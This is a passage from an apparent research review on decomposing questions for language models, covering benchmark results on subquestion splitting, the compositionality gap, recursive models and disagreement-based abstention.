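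The papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59% on adherence. Elicit's method and the four failed refinements did no better. Accuracy understates how much the final version improved. Elicit's method missed the information in 51 of the 56 arms that had any, and the final version missed it in 18.

Reppert and colleagues tested whether the refinements carried over by trying three of them on 100 questions from QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers. Elicit's method scored 38%, the new selection step 55%, selection with pruning 53%, and selection with examples for answering 69%. The methods ranked in the same order on adherence, and Reppert and colleagues take this as some evidence that the decompositions generalise. The placebo task is a counterexample, because the new selection step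 scored 65% on classification and 10% on description there, with three fewer successful trials than Elicit's method in each case.

### Better questions or better retrieval

Most of these refinements changed $h$, the settings of each call, rather than $d$, the subquestions. For adherence and QASPER, the model answered the same question throughout, but with different paragraphs and examples in the prompt. Even in the successful branch of the placebo case, the model answered the same question about each piece of the paper. Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions mostly help the model use long texts more effectively. A current model that can read the whole paper at once might gain much less from them.

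The experiments are more informative about revision. The developers knew the subject and had the traces, but they couldn't predict which changes would help. They learned this by scoring every version against the correct answers, which they always had. Without those answers, they would have had good reasons to trust the branch about arms and to keep the pruning step.

Choosing the best of several versions also makes the chosen version look better than it is. If seven versions each had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the best score on 50 questions would average about 69%. Here the effect is smaller because the versions read the same papers. The gain on adherence from 53% to 70% is probably too large to be luck. Reppert and colleagues report a $p$-value of 0.006 for this gain, but say the true $p$-value is somewhat higher because many of the arms come from the same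 papers.

There is another reason to expect some exaggeration. Reppert and colleagues describe the test sets as held out, but the numbers of errors they report diagnosing, such as 14 misclassified trials and 64 wrong adherence answers, match the scores on those sets. If they diagnosed these errors before choosing the refinements, they partly fitted the program to the questions they tested it on.

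### Ranked alternatives from one decomposer

According to Yang and colleagues, a split written by a person saves the model from planning, varies less from run to run, and lets the designer build in checks for known weaknesses. A model can tailor the split to each question, which a prewritten split can't do, but it may skip a necessary subquestion or add irrelevant ones.

In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice among a model's candidate splits matters. They trained a small model to split a HotpotQA question into two subquestions without using human-written splits. Another model answered the subquestions. A third, the recomposition model, received the results, the original question and its ten paragraphs of evidence. This raised the F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from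 77.0 to 80.1.

They then took the decomposer's five most probable splits of each question and trained a separate recomposition model for each rank. The F1 score never fell below 79.3, so on average, using a lower-ranked split instead of the most probable one made little difference.

The design hides much of the effect that changing the split could have. The recomposition model was given the whole question and all the evidence, and could do fairly well without subquestions, as the baseline of 77.0 shows. Each recomposition model could also adapt to splits of its own rank. The five candidates came from one decomposer and may have differed in only a few words. And because Perez and colleagues compared average scores, we don't know how many individual answers changed.

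Their other experiments suggest that the subquestions worked mainly as search queries. Subquestions drawn at random from a large collection, with the names replaced by names from the original question where possible, raised the score to 78.4. The quality of the split mattered more on a version of the benchmark with paragraphs designed to defeat shortcuts, where the score was 65.2 without a split, 70.9 with random subquestions and 76.2 with the decomposer's subquestions.

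The recomposition model didn't require the subquestions as input. It scored 80.2 with only the sub-answers, which were whole sentences from the evidence, and 76.9 with only the subquestions. For the question "Are both Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier from the same country?", the decomposer produced the subquestion "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?" This was still enough to find the sentence that describes Coldplay as a British band, and the final answer was right.

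### Stronger decomposers and stronger answerers

When Perez and colleagues used a much weaker model to answer the subquestions, the final score fell only from 80.1 to 79.9. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the choice of answering model mattered a lot. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters in all nine pairings of decomposer and answerer on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A larger model helped in either role, but much more as the answerer. They recommend using a strong model to answer the subquestions and a model that can follow basic instructions to write them.

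The two results are compatible. In Perez and colleagues' system, the sub-answers only had to point to useful sentences, and the recomposition model could recover from a bad sub-answer, whereas the answering model in Liu and colleagues' system did all the mathematics. A capable answerer may also solve a problem despite a poor plan, which would make the decomposer look less important. Liu and colleagues tested only one decomposition method and one benchmark in this way, so the advice may not hold for questions where finding the right subquestions is the hard part.

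Small decomposers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, also often failed to write a plan in the required format. Versions trained to reason did much better at these sizes, but at 14 billion parameters the reasoning version wrote more invalid plans than the ordinary one.

Liu and colleagues also compared decomposition methods with a single model, GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the scores over five runs:

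| | MATH | HumanEval | HotpotQA | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct prompt | 17.1 | 83.6 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 51.4 |
| Chain of thought | 50.1 | 86.2 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| One step at a time | 44.7 | 89.9 | 53.3 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Full plan, steps in a chain | 52.1 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.3 |
| Full plan, steps in a graph | 48.0 | 84.3 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

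In the story tasks, the model writes a story that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions. With ReAct, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. ReAct did best on programming and worst on HotpotQA, where it scored seven points below a direct prompt.

The last two rows come closest to comparing two kinds of split. With both methods, the model writes a full plan and then carries out the steps in separate calls. In a chain, each step feeds into the next, while a graph allows independent steps to run side by side. The graph scored almost 10 points higher on stories with ten trivia questions, and the chain scored 4 points higher on MATH. This makes sense, because the trivia questions don't depend on one another, while the steps of a mathematical solution usually do. But the model wrote a new plan for each method, so the steps may have differed in content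 as well as order.

Liu and colleagues' system for picking a method has a model rate its confidence in each solution and tries another method if the rating is below 0.7. On HumanEval, starting with a random method instead of a chosen one lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 87.2% and more than tripled the number of tokens. The drop in accuracy is only about two problems, so the main benefit of choosing a method was saving money.

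### Decomposers on unfamiliar questions

A model can also learn to decompose questions from human-written examples, but what it learns may not carry over to other questions. Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, trained copies of Flan-T5, a small language model, on different datasets of decompositions. The copy trained on MuSiQue reproduced the reference decomposition word for word for 16% of new MuSiQue questions, but for none of the questions in Break, another human-written dataset. The copy trained on Break did so for 18% of Break questions and none of the MuSiQue questions.

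These figures exaggerate the failure. A valid split in different words doesn't count as a match, and the people who wrote the splits in Break had to use a restricted vocabulary. A better test is whether the splits lead to correct answers. Han and Gardent kept the answering model fixed, gave it the relevant passages, and changed only the decomposer. These are the F1 scores of the final answers with Llama 3.1 8B answering:

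| Decomposer | Break | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phi 3.5-mini | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Flan-T5, trained on human-written splits | 62.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on model-written splits | 66.7 | 63.4 |

On MuSiQue, changing the decomposer moved the score by almost 14 points, compared with less than one point in Perez and colleagues' test. Here the decompositions came from different models, and the answering model had to work through the subquestions in order. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered instead, the range on MuSiQue narrowed to 7.6 points, so the harm from a poor decomposition depends partly on the answering model.

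No decomposer was best on both datasets. Gemma's splits led to slightly better answers than GPT-4o's on Break but the worst answers in the table on MuSiQue. All the prompts included examples from the dataset being tested, so a lack of examples doesn't explain this reversal.

Similarity to a human-written split was also a poor predictor of answer scores. On MuSiQue, the trained Flan-T5 reproduced the reference split 16% of the time, against 0.7% for GPT-4o, and was closer to it on two looser measures, but its splits led to answers that scored 5 points lower.

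The last row of the table shows a method for training decomposers with very few human-written splits. Four small models each wrote a split for every training question, then ranked all four splits and chose the best by vote. Han and Gardent then trained Llama on the winning splits, which raised its score by about 5 points on Break and 6 on MuSiQue. The votes roughly matched the quality of the answers. All four models ranked Phi's splits lowest on Break and Gemma's lowest on MuSiQue, and those splits led to the worst answers. Adding four weaker models to the vote didn't improve the selection.

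The benefit of this training carried over to the other dataset for Llama but not consistently for Qwen. After training on splits of Break questions, Llama wrote better splits of MuSiQue questions than before, and the final answers were as good or slightly better.

### Splits chosen at run time

In the methods above, someone fixes the general form of the split before the model starts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves even that to the model. The system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment and at first gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up, and call a language model on the pieces, in a loop if necessary. It receives a shortened version of the output and keeps writing code until it has an answer.

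*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier system that also lets a model open a new programming session for each subtask. The new session shares no variables with the old one, so the model has to pass on any information the subtask needs, much as in factored decomposition.

Zhang and colleagues varied how deeply the model could nest its splits. At depth 0 it can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models on pieces of the text, and at depths 2 and 3 those models can split their pieces in turn. The table gives scores on OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and on a harder version that requires comparing pairs of entries:

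| | No system | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Deeper nesting helped GPT-5 most on the version of OOLONG with pairs, where the work grows with the square of the list's length. Qwen3-Coder did best at depth 1 on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that it often makes syntax errors in its code, and that deeper nesting lets the calls below it make the same errors. OOLONG has 50 tasks and the version with pairs has 20, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

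*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this experiment with two other models. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the text directly, 60.0% at recursion depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7% under the same three conditions. Its 0% is misleading, because the model found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Some of the failures within the recursive system were also formatting errors, such as returning a line of code instead of the answer.

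Wang ran each condition once on 20 tasks, so each drop from depth 1 to depth 2 on OOLONG amounts to less than two tasks. Kimi's 27-point loss from using the system at all is more convincing. The texts in this test had at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length of those Zhang and colleagues used for OOLONG, and Kimi could evidently handle them without splitting.

One of DeepSeek's errors shows what can go wrong when a model manages its own context. The task was to find "special magic numbers" hidden in a long text. At depth 2, the model ignored the text and answered from general knowledge. It gave 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. When it read the text directly, it got all 20 such tasks right.

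### Hints, first attempts and training

Zhang and colleagues also compared a model's own splits with splits that follow advice. They used LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems made up of subproblems that depend on one another, and gave GPT-5.2 hints on how to decompose them. These are the percentages solved:

| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
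| GPT-5.2 directly | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Recursive system, own splits | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| Recursive system, with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

When the model chose its own splits, it gained 12 points overall over the direct answer, but it did far better in logic and chess and far worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints, the system beat the direct answer in every subject. So even a strong recent model can have trouble finding a good split, mainly in certain subjects.

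The hints had an unusual advantage, however, because the problems in this benchmark are designed as linked subproblems. A person who knows this can tell the model to map out the links and solve each part in turn. The hints may also have led the model to use the system's tools properly, which would help even if its earlier splits had been sound.

Zhang and colleagues put examples of successful runs into GPT-5's instructions for OOLONG, and this improved both its first split and its final score, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but runs that began with a good one did better overall. This may be partly because hard tasks lead to both bad first splits and wrong answers.

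When a model chooses its own split, every run can use a different one. Variation between runs then mixes sampling noise with decomposition dependence. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance on a single question is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid d)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid d]),$$

where the second term is the part due to the split. Suppose that a model picks one of two splits with equal probability and is right 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other. The total variance is 0.21, and the split accounts for only 0.04 of it, even though choosing the better split every time would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%. To estimate the two terms, a researcher can save the splits from several runs and repeat the answering stage several times with each.

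Models can also learn to make better splits within such a system. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected runs by a much larger model, on tasks unrelated to their four main benchmarks. They focused on writing code and launching calls, reasoning that answering a subquestion takes roughly the same skills as ordinary question answering. The training improved the model's scores in the recursive system by a median of 28%. The trained model also made fewer mistakes in using the system, so better splits explain only part of the gain.

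A second training experiment used reinforcement learning to reward a 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers on a task of finding repeated passages in a long text. The model trained on texts of 64,000 tokens with two passages to track, and it also improved on texts of a million tokens with eight passages. The reward relied on answers that a program could check, so this method, like the revisions at Ought, needs an answer key.

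## Why a model can answer the parts and still miss the whole

A model can answer every subquestion in a good decomposition correctly and still get the original question wrong. Press, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). Their *compositionality gap* covers only the questions whose subquestions the model answers correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model gets wrong when asked directly:

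$$G = \frac{N(\text{all parts right, whole wrong})}{N(\text{all parts right})}.$$

Suppose a model tries 1,000 two-step questions. It gets both subquestions right for 500, but answers the full question correctly for only 300 of those. It misses the other 200, so its gap is 200/500, or 40%. A larger model might get both subquestions right for 800 questions and the full question right for 480 of those. The larger model answers more subquestions and more full questions correctly, but its gap is still 40%.

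Press and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the GPT-3 models. Larger models knew more facts, but the gap stayed at about 40%. In newer models the gap shrinks with size, though slowly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025) asked models to give only the answer on tasks such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but didn't improve between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

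Models can get somewhat better at combining facts even if the gap stays the same, because each model's gap is measured only on questions whose parts it answers correctly. A larger model can answer parts about more obscure facts, and these may be harder to combine. Comparing two models only on questions whose parts both answer correctly would remove this problem.

The gap is also larger for longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions by whether two small models got the parts and the whole right. Their counts give these gaps:

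| Facts in the chain | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J 6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Recent large models still have trouble combining facts when they must answer immediately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Some of the errors may come from not knowing one of the facts, but the questions use facts that models generally know.

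### Replacing a part with the model's own answer

Measuring the compositionality gap requires knowing the correct answers. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) instead compares a model's answers with one another. It replaces part of a question with the model's own answer to that part and checks whether the final answer stays the same.

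A model can be tested on the expression $(2 \times 3) + (6/2)$. It first evaluates $2 \times 3$, $6/2$ and the whole expression in separate prompts. If it answers 6 and 3 for the parts, it is then given $6 + (6/2)$ and $(2 \times 3) + 3$. A consistent model gives both of these the same answer it gave the original. If it answers 9 for $6 + (6/2)$ but 12 for the original, it hasn't combined the parts in the way its separate answers imply.

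The test expressions were much harder than this one. Chen and colleagues generated 400 at random, with numbers up to 999 and as many as five levels of nesting. They also used GeoQuery, where a model translates questions about American geography into database queries. In that task, they checked whether the model's translation of a phrase appeared inside its translation of the full question.

GPT-4 and davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022, were the most consistent of the models tested, but both were consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on GeoQuery. GPT-4 did significantly better than davinci-003 on arithmetic. The models always produced their most probable output, so random sampling doesn't explain the mismatches.

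In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model got the part right but its final answer changed after the substitution. On GeoQuery, a wrong translation of the phrase caused about 41% of the inconsistencies. In the other 59%, the phrase's correct translation was missing from the translation of the whole question. Some of these may be differences in notation. For instance, a model might translate "Texas" as a state ID on its own and as a state name inside a longer question.

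The published rate measures decomposition dependence only approximately, because it requires the sub-answer to be correct. Suppose a model answers 5 to $2 \times 3$, and then 8 to both $5 + (6/2)$ and the original expression. The final answer doesn't depend on the split, but Chen and colleagues count the case as inconsistent because 5 is the wrong value for $2 \times 3$. Bottman and colleagues' operadic consistency, by contrast, measures only whether the final answers agree.

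### Known facts that don't combine

A model may answer a subquestion correctly by luck. If it then misses the whole question, the compositionality gap counts the miss as a failure to combine facts, even though the model didn't reliably know one of them. To avoid this, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, apply two checks before they test the whole question. The model must correctly answer every rewording of a question about each fact, and it must answer each subquestion correctly on its own. Adding the rewording check to the subquestion check excluded another 15% to 44% of the questions, depending on the model.

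Their main benchmark has 390 questions built from 79 historical facts. Some ask which of two events came first. Others ask the model to rank several events, find those that came after a given event, or find one that happened between two others. The standard prompt asks for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. These are the failure rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that passed both checks:

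| Facts to combine | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard prompt (%) | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| Asked to think step by step (%) | 12.5 | 39.3 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they combined facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 all gave stable answers about 88% to 90% of the time, but Qwen3-8B never failed when it had to combine two facts, while DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of the time. Yu and colleagues call this difference composition collapse. The 47% figure comes from a very small sample, with 9 failures on 19 questions.

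The type of question mattered as much as the number of facts. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed on 38.5% of the questions about what came after an event and on 92.9% of the rankings. A ranking is wrong if even one pair of events is out of order, so there are more ways to get it wrong. Turning on reasoning mode, which lets the model write more before answering, fixed 13 of its 18 failures with four facts, 7 of 10 with six, and 3 of 4 with eight.

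Yu and colleagues also sorted 251 failures by type. These came from two other sets of questions, one with shorter chains and one that added scientific facts:

| Type of failure | Count |
|---|---:|
| Events in the wrong order or on the wrong side of a boundary | 88 |
| Scoring or format problem | 70 |
| Wrong kind of answer | 31 |
| Model declined to answer | 27 |
| Lost one of the conditions | 25 |
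| Attached a fact to the wrong event | 10 |

The model's reasoning was largely correct in the 70 cases (28%) with scoring or format problems. Yu and colleagues count the other 181 as failures to combine facts, but their own examples suggest that this count is too high. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct, but the benchmark's expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another question asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb. The expected answer is the French Revolution, which came before both.

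The automatic grader also rejected many good answers. It accepted only about 57% of the answers that a human annotator considered correct, although the sample deliberately included many borderline cases. Yu and colleagues therefore describe their failure rates as upper bounds.

They also report a failure rate of 88.9% even when the prompt supplies all the facts, but their detailed results contradict this. On one set of 33 questions about spatial relations, the model got 97% right, which allows only one failure, yet the same table lists 11 failures among 12 of those questions. So this test can't rule out that the model had trouble retrieving facts it had already given correctly.

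Training on such questions reduced the failures. After reinforcement learning on questions that combine two, four or six facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failure rate fell from 69.8% to 8.5% on four-fact questions, but only from 81.1% to 71.9% on eight-fact questions. Adding eight-fact questions to the training lowered the eight-fact failure rate to 36.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on one length carries over only weakly to others. But the numbers of training questions match the numbers of benchmark questions at those lengths. If they are the same questions, the model may have memorized the answers.

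### A linking fact that arrives too late

One explanation for the gap is that the model, which processes text through a fixed stack of layers, works out the linking fact too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how six models with 32 to 80 layers complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, without writing anything in between.

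To find where Lennon appears, Biran and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the word "Imagine" into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. If the model then names Lennon, the state contained that information. In this test, the linking fact usually appeared in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. They suggest that if the linking fact appears late, the model may already have passed the layers that store the fact about Lennon's wife.

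They tested this by copying the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue, which gave it a second pass through some of its layers. Across the models, this produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the cases where the model had known both facts but failed to combine them.

That success rate comes from a lenient test, because Biran and colleagues counted a case as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and they report no control with unrelated states, so some successes could be luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. The linking fact first appeared later in failures than in correct answers for only four of the six models. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and layer 8.9 in correct answers, but in another of the four the delay was only 0.2 layers.

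Later work suggests that a model may not always recall the facts in a chain one after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of test on longer chains. With four facts, the final answer became detectable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first linking fact at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them in later layers. They didn't find this reversal in chains of two facts, so it doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues' findings.

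Some correct answers show no sign of a linking fact. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when a model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared first. When the model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director never became visible, even in correct answers. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the linking fact was visible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that even when a model retrieves the linking fact correctly, its higher layers often don't use it.

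Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models on invented facts and then asking questions that combine two of them. Without written reasoning, the models failed completely when the two facts came from separate documents, but had some success when both were in the same training document or in the prompt. A model may therefore know two facts but have trouble linking them because it never saw them together.

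### Right answers from wrong parts

A model can also answer the whole correctly while getting a part wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. A model could get this right without having learned either fact, because her name often appears near "United States" in its training data or because the United States is a common answer to such questions.

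To prevent such *shortcuts*, Yang and colleagues exclude questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in the training data. Biran and colleagues test for shortcuts by deleting part of the question. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it can answer without identifying the performer, so they discard the question for that model. This test and a similar one that removes the song title excluded about 10% to 14% of their questions, depending on the model.

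A shortcut makes direct answers look better and decomposed answers look worse. A model that hasn't learned Johansson's birth year may answer "1986" to the first subquestion, then correctly answer that no Summer Olympics took place that year. Decomposing the question replaces a right answer with a wrong one, though it also exposes a gap in what the model has learned.

*AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark of practical questions that combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. On average, models got both steps right for about 80% of questions when asked them separately, but answered only 51% of the whole questions correctly, a drop of 29 points. When they got a whole question wrong, they had got both steps right about three-quarters of the time. These averages imply that models got both steps right but the whole wrong on about 37% of questions,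 and the whole right with at least one step wrong on about 8%. The drop was as large for reasoning models as for ordinary ones.

### What an explicit split can repair

Whether splitting helps depends on both kinds of mismatch. Let $a$ be the share of questions whose parts the model all answers correctly, $G$ the compositionality gap, and $b$ the share of questions it gets right as wholes despite a wrong part. If recomposition succeeds with probability $r$ when every sub-answer is right, and a wrong sub-answer always ruins the result, then

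$$\text{direct accuracy} = a(1-G) + b, \qquad \text{decomposed accuracy} = ar.$$

In the earlier example, the model answered both parts correctly for 500 of 1,000 questions and had a gap of 40%, so it answered 300 of those questions correctly when asked directly. If it also got 50 others right by shortcuts, its direct accuracy is 35%. Splitting the questions raises accuracy to 50% if the model always combines the partial answers correctly, but lowers it to 30% if the model does so only 60% of the time.

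Press and colleagues' remedy, *self-ask* prompting, has the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat this until it can answer the original question. This should help when the model would otherwise retrieve the linking fact in too late a layer to use it. Once the words "John Lennon" are in the text, the model can use them from its first layer onwards to look up his wife. Self-ask should also help when the model learned the facts from separate documents, since the first fact is already in the text when the model looks up the second. But self-ask can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know, and the model still has to combine its sub-answers.

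Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, separate some of these cases by giving models increasing amounts of help. For each of 354 mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap of intermediate steps. The models then tried each problem alone, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap and the correct answer to every step. They also tried each step separately. The roadmaps left out the final step, which would have given away the answer. With eight attempts per problem, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved these numbers of problems at least once:

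| Help given | Problems solved |
|---|---:|
| None | 96 |
| General advice to split the problem | 96 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong answers to the steps | 119 |
| Correct roadmap with right answers to the steps | 140 |

General advice to split the problem didn't help, but a good split did, so part of the model's difficulty was finding the right steps. Wrong answers to the steps did little damage, perhaps because the model worked out the steps for itself. Right answers helped with some of the remaining problems.

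The models could solve every step separately but never the whole problem in 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, even when given the answers to all the steps. The range fell to 24% to 37% after Wang and colleagues removed likely grading errors. These shares don't generalize to all mathematics problems, because the researchers selected problems that an earlier Qwen model had failed to solve whole but could solve in parts. They also counted a step as solved if the model got it right once in eight attempts, a much weaker standard than in *Composition Collapse*.

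Some of these failures came from roadmaps that omitted a necessary step, which a better decomposition could fix. Others were failures of recomposition. Wang and colleagues gave 18 problems that they had judged to be genuine recomposition failures to another 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, along with the roadmap and the answer to every step. It solved 16 at least once in eight attempts, although five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers. On one problem, Qwen3-8B got both steps right every time it attempted them separately, but it failed all eight attempts at the whole problem even when given both answers. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, solved that problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

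## How often whole and split answers disagree, and what disagreement signals

Researchers can measure the compositionality gap only on questions with known answers. When the answer isn't known, someone can still ask the question both whole and split and compare the answers. Two studies from 2026 measured how often the two answers match and tested whether a mismatch is a useful warning.

### One decomposition, carried out in different ways

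Madhwal and colleagues gave nine models 1,433 questions from six multi-hop benchmarks. The models had to answer without documents or search. A language model wrote each decomposition or adapted one from the benchmark, and the researchers checked it by hand.

Each model answered every question directly, with all the subquestions in one call, and with a separate call for each. With separate calls, a final call shows the model the original question and the chain of sub-answers, and tells it to rely only on the chain. These are some of the results, in percent, with changes in points:

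| Benchmark and model | Direct accuracy | Change, one call | Change, separate calls | Agreement with direct, one call | Agreement with direct, separate calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bamboogle, Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7 | +26.8 | +29.3 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Bamboogle, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | +1.6 | +1.5 | 91.1 | 89.4 |
| Bamboogle, GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 72B | 23.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 | 29.1 | 23.8 |
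| MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 | 53.9 | +0.4 | −7.8 | 64.9 | 59.7 |

Separate calls raised Qwen's accuracy by 29.3 points on Bamboogle but lowered GPT-5.1's by 7.8 on MuSiQue. Part of this difference comes from the benchmarks, because Qwen gained only about 3 points on MuSiQue. But across the whole study, separate calls usually helped the weaker models and hurt the stronger ones, raising accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons for the six open-weight models and lowering it in 16 of 18 for the three closed ones.

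Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalised the reasoning that a decomposition supplies. But the direct prompt asks only for a one-line answer, and GPT-5.1 was set to reason before replying. A model that doesn't reason first can write out intermediate steps only when it gets the subquestions. The difference between models may therefore have as much to do with whether they reason first as with their size.

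GPT-5.1's average accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 0.4 points, which amounts to one question out of 282. But its direct answer differed from its one-call answer on about 99 of those questions, or about a third.

Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5.1 has no temperature setting to control how randomly it picks words, so Madhwal and colleagues ran it at its default. They don't report how often two runs of the same prompt agree, which the noise correction requires. But two of their other results suggest that noise isn't the main cause. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro always choose its most probable words, and its direct answers still differed from its answers with separate calls on 45% of MuSiQue questions. They also had GPT-5.1 answer questions directly seven times. Judging from their scores, at least four of the seven answers matched on about 97% of MuSiQue questions, though as many as three could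 still have differed.

The decompositions may also cause some disagreements. The paper's illustration asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The last subquestion, as printed, asks for a city, while the original question asks for a country. Another example asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. The model's first sub-answer was Lahore, in the Pakistani province, but the expected area of 310 km² fits Ludhiana, in the Indian state. The question is ambiguous, although Madhwal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inconsistent knowledge of city boundaries.

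### Declining to answer when the answers differ

Madhwal and colleagues use a rule they call disagreement-based abstention. The model answers a question twice, once directly and once through a decomposition. If the two answers differ in meaning, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, it gives the direct answer.

They score the rule by how well it detects wrong direct answers. One of their measures is AUROC, which for a yes-or-no rule is the average of two shares: the wrong answers that the rule withholds and the right answers that it lets through. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the scores for GPT-5.1:

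| Rule | Bamboogle | CRAG | FRAMES | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask the model "Are you sure?" | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Let the model say "I don't know" | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement, one call | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
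| "Are you sure?" or disagreement, one call | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

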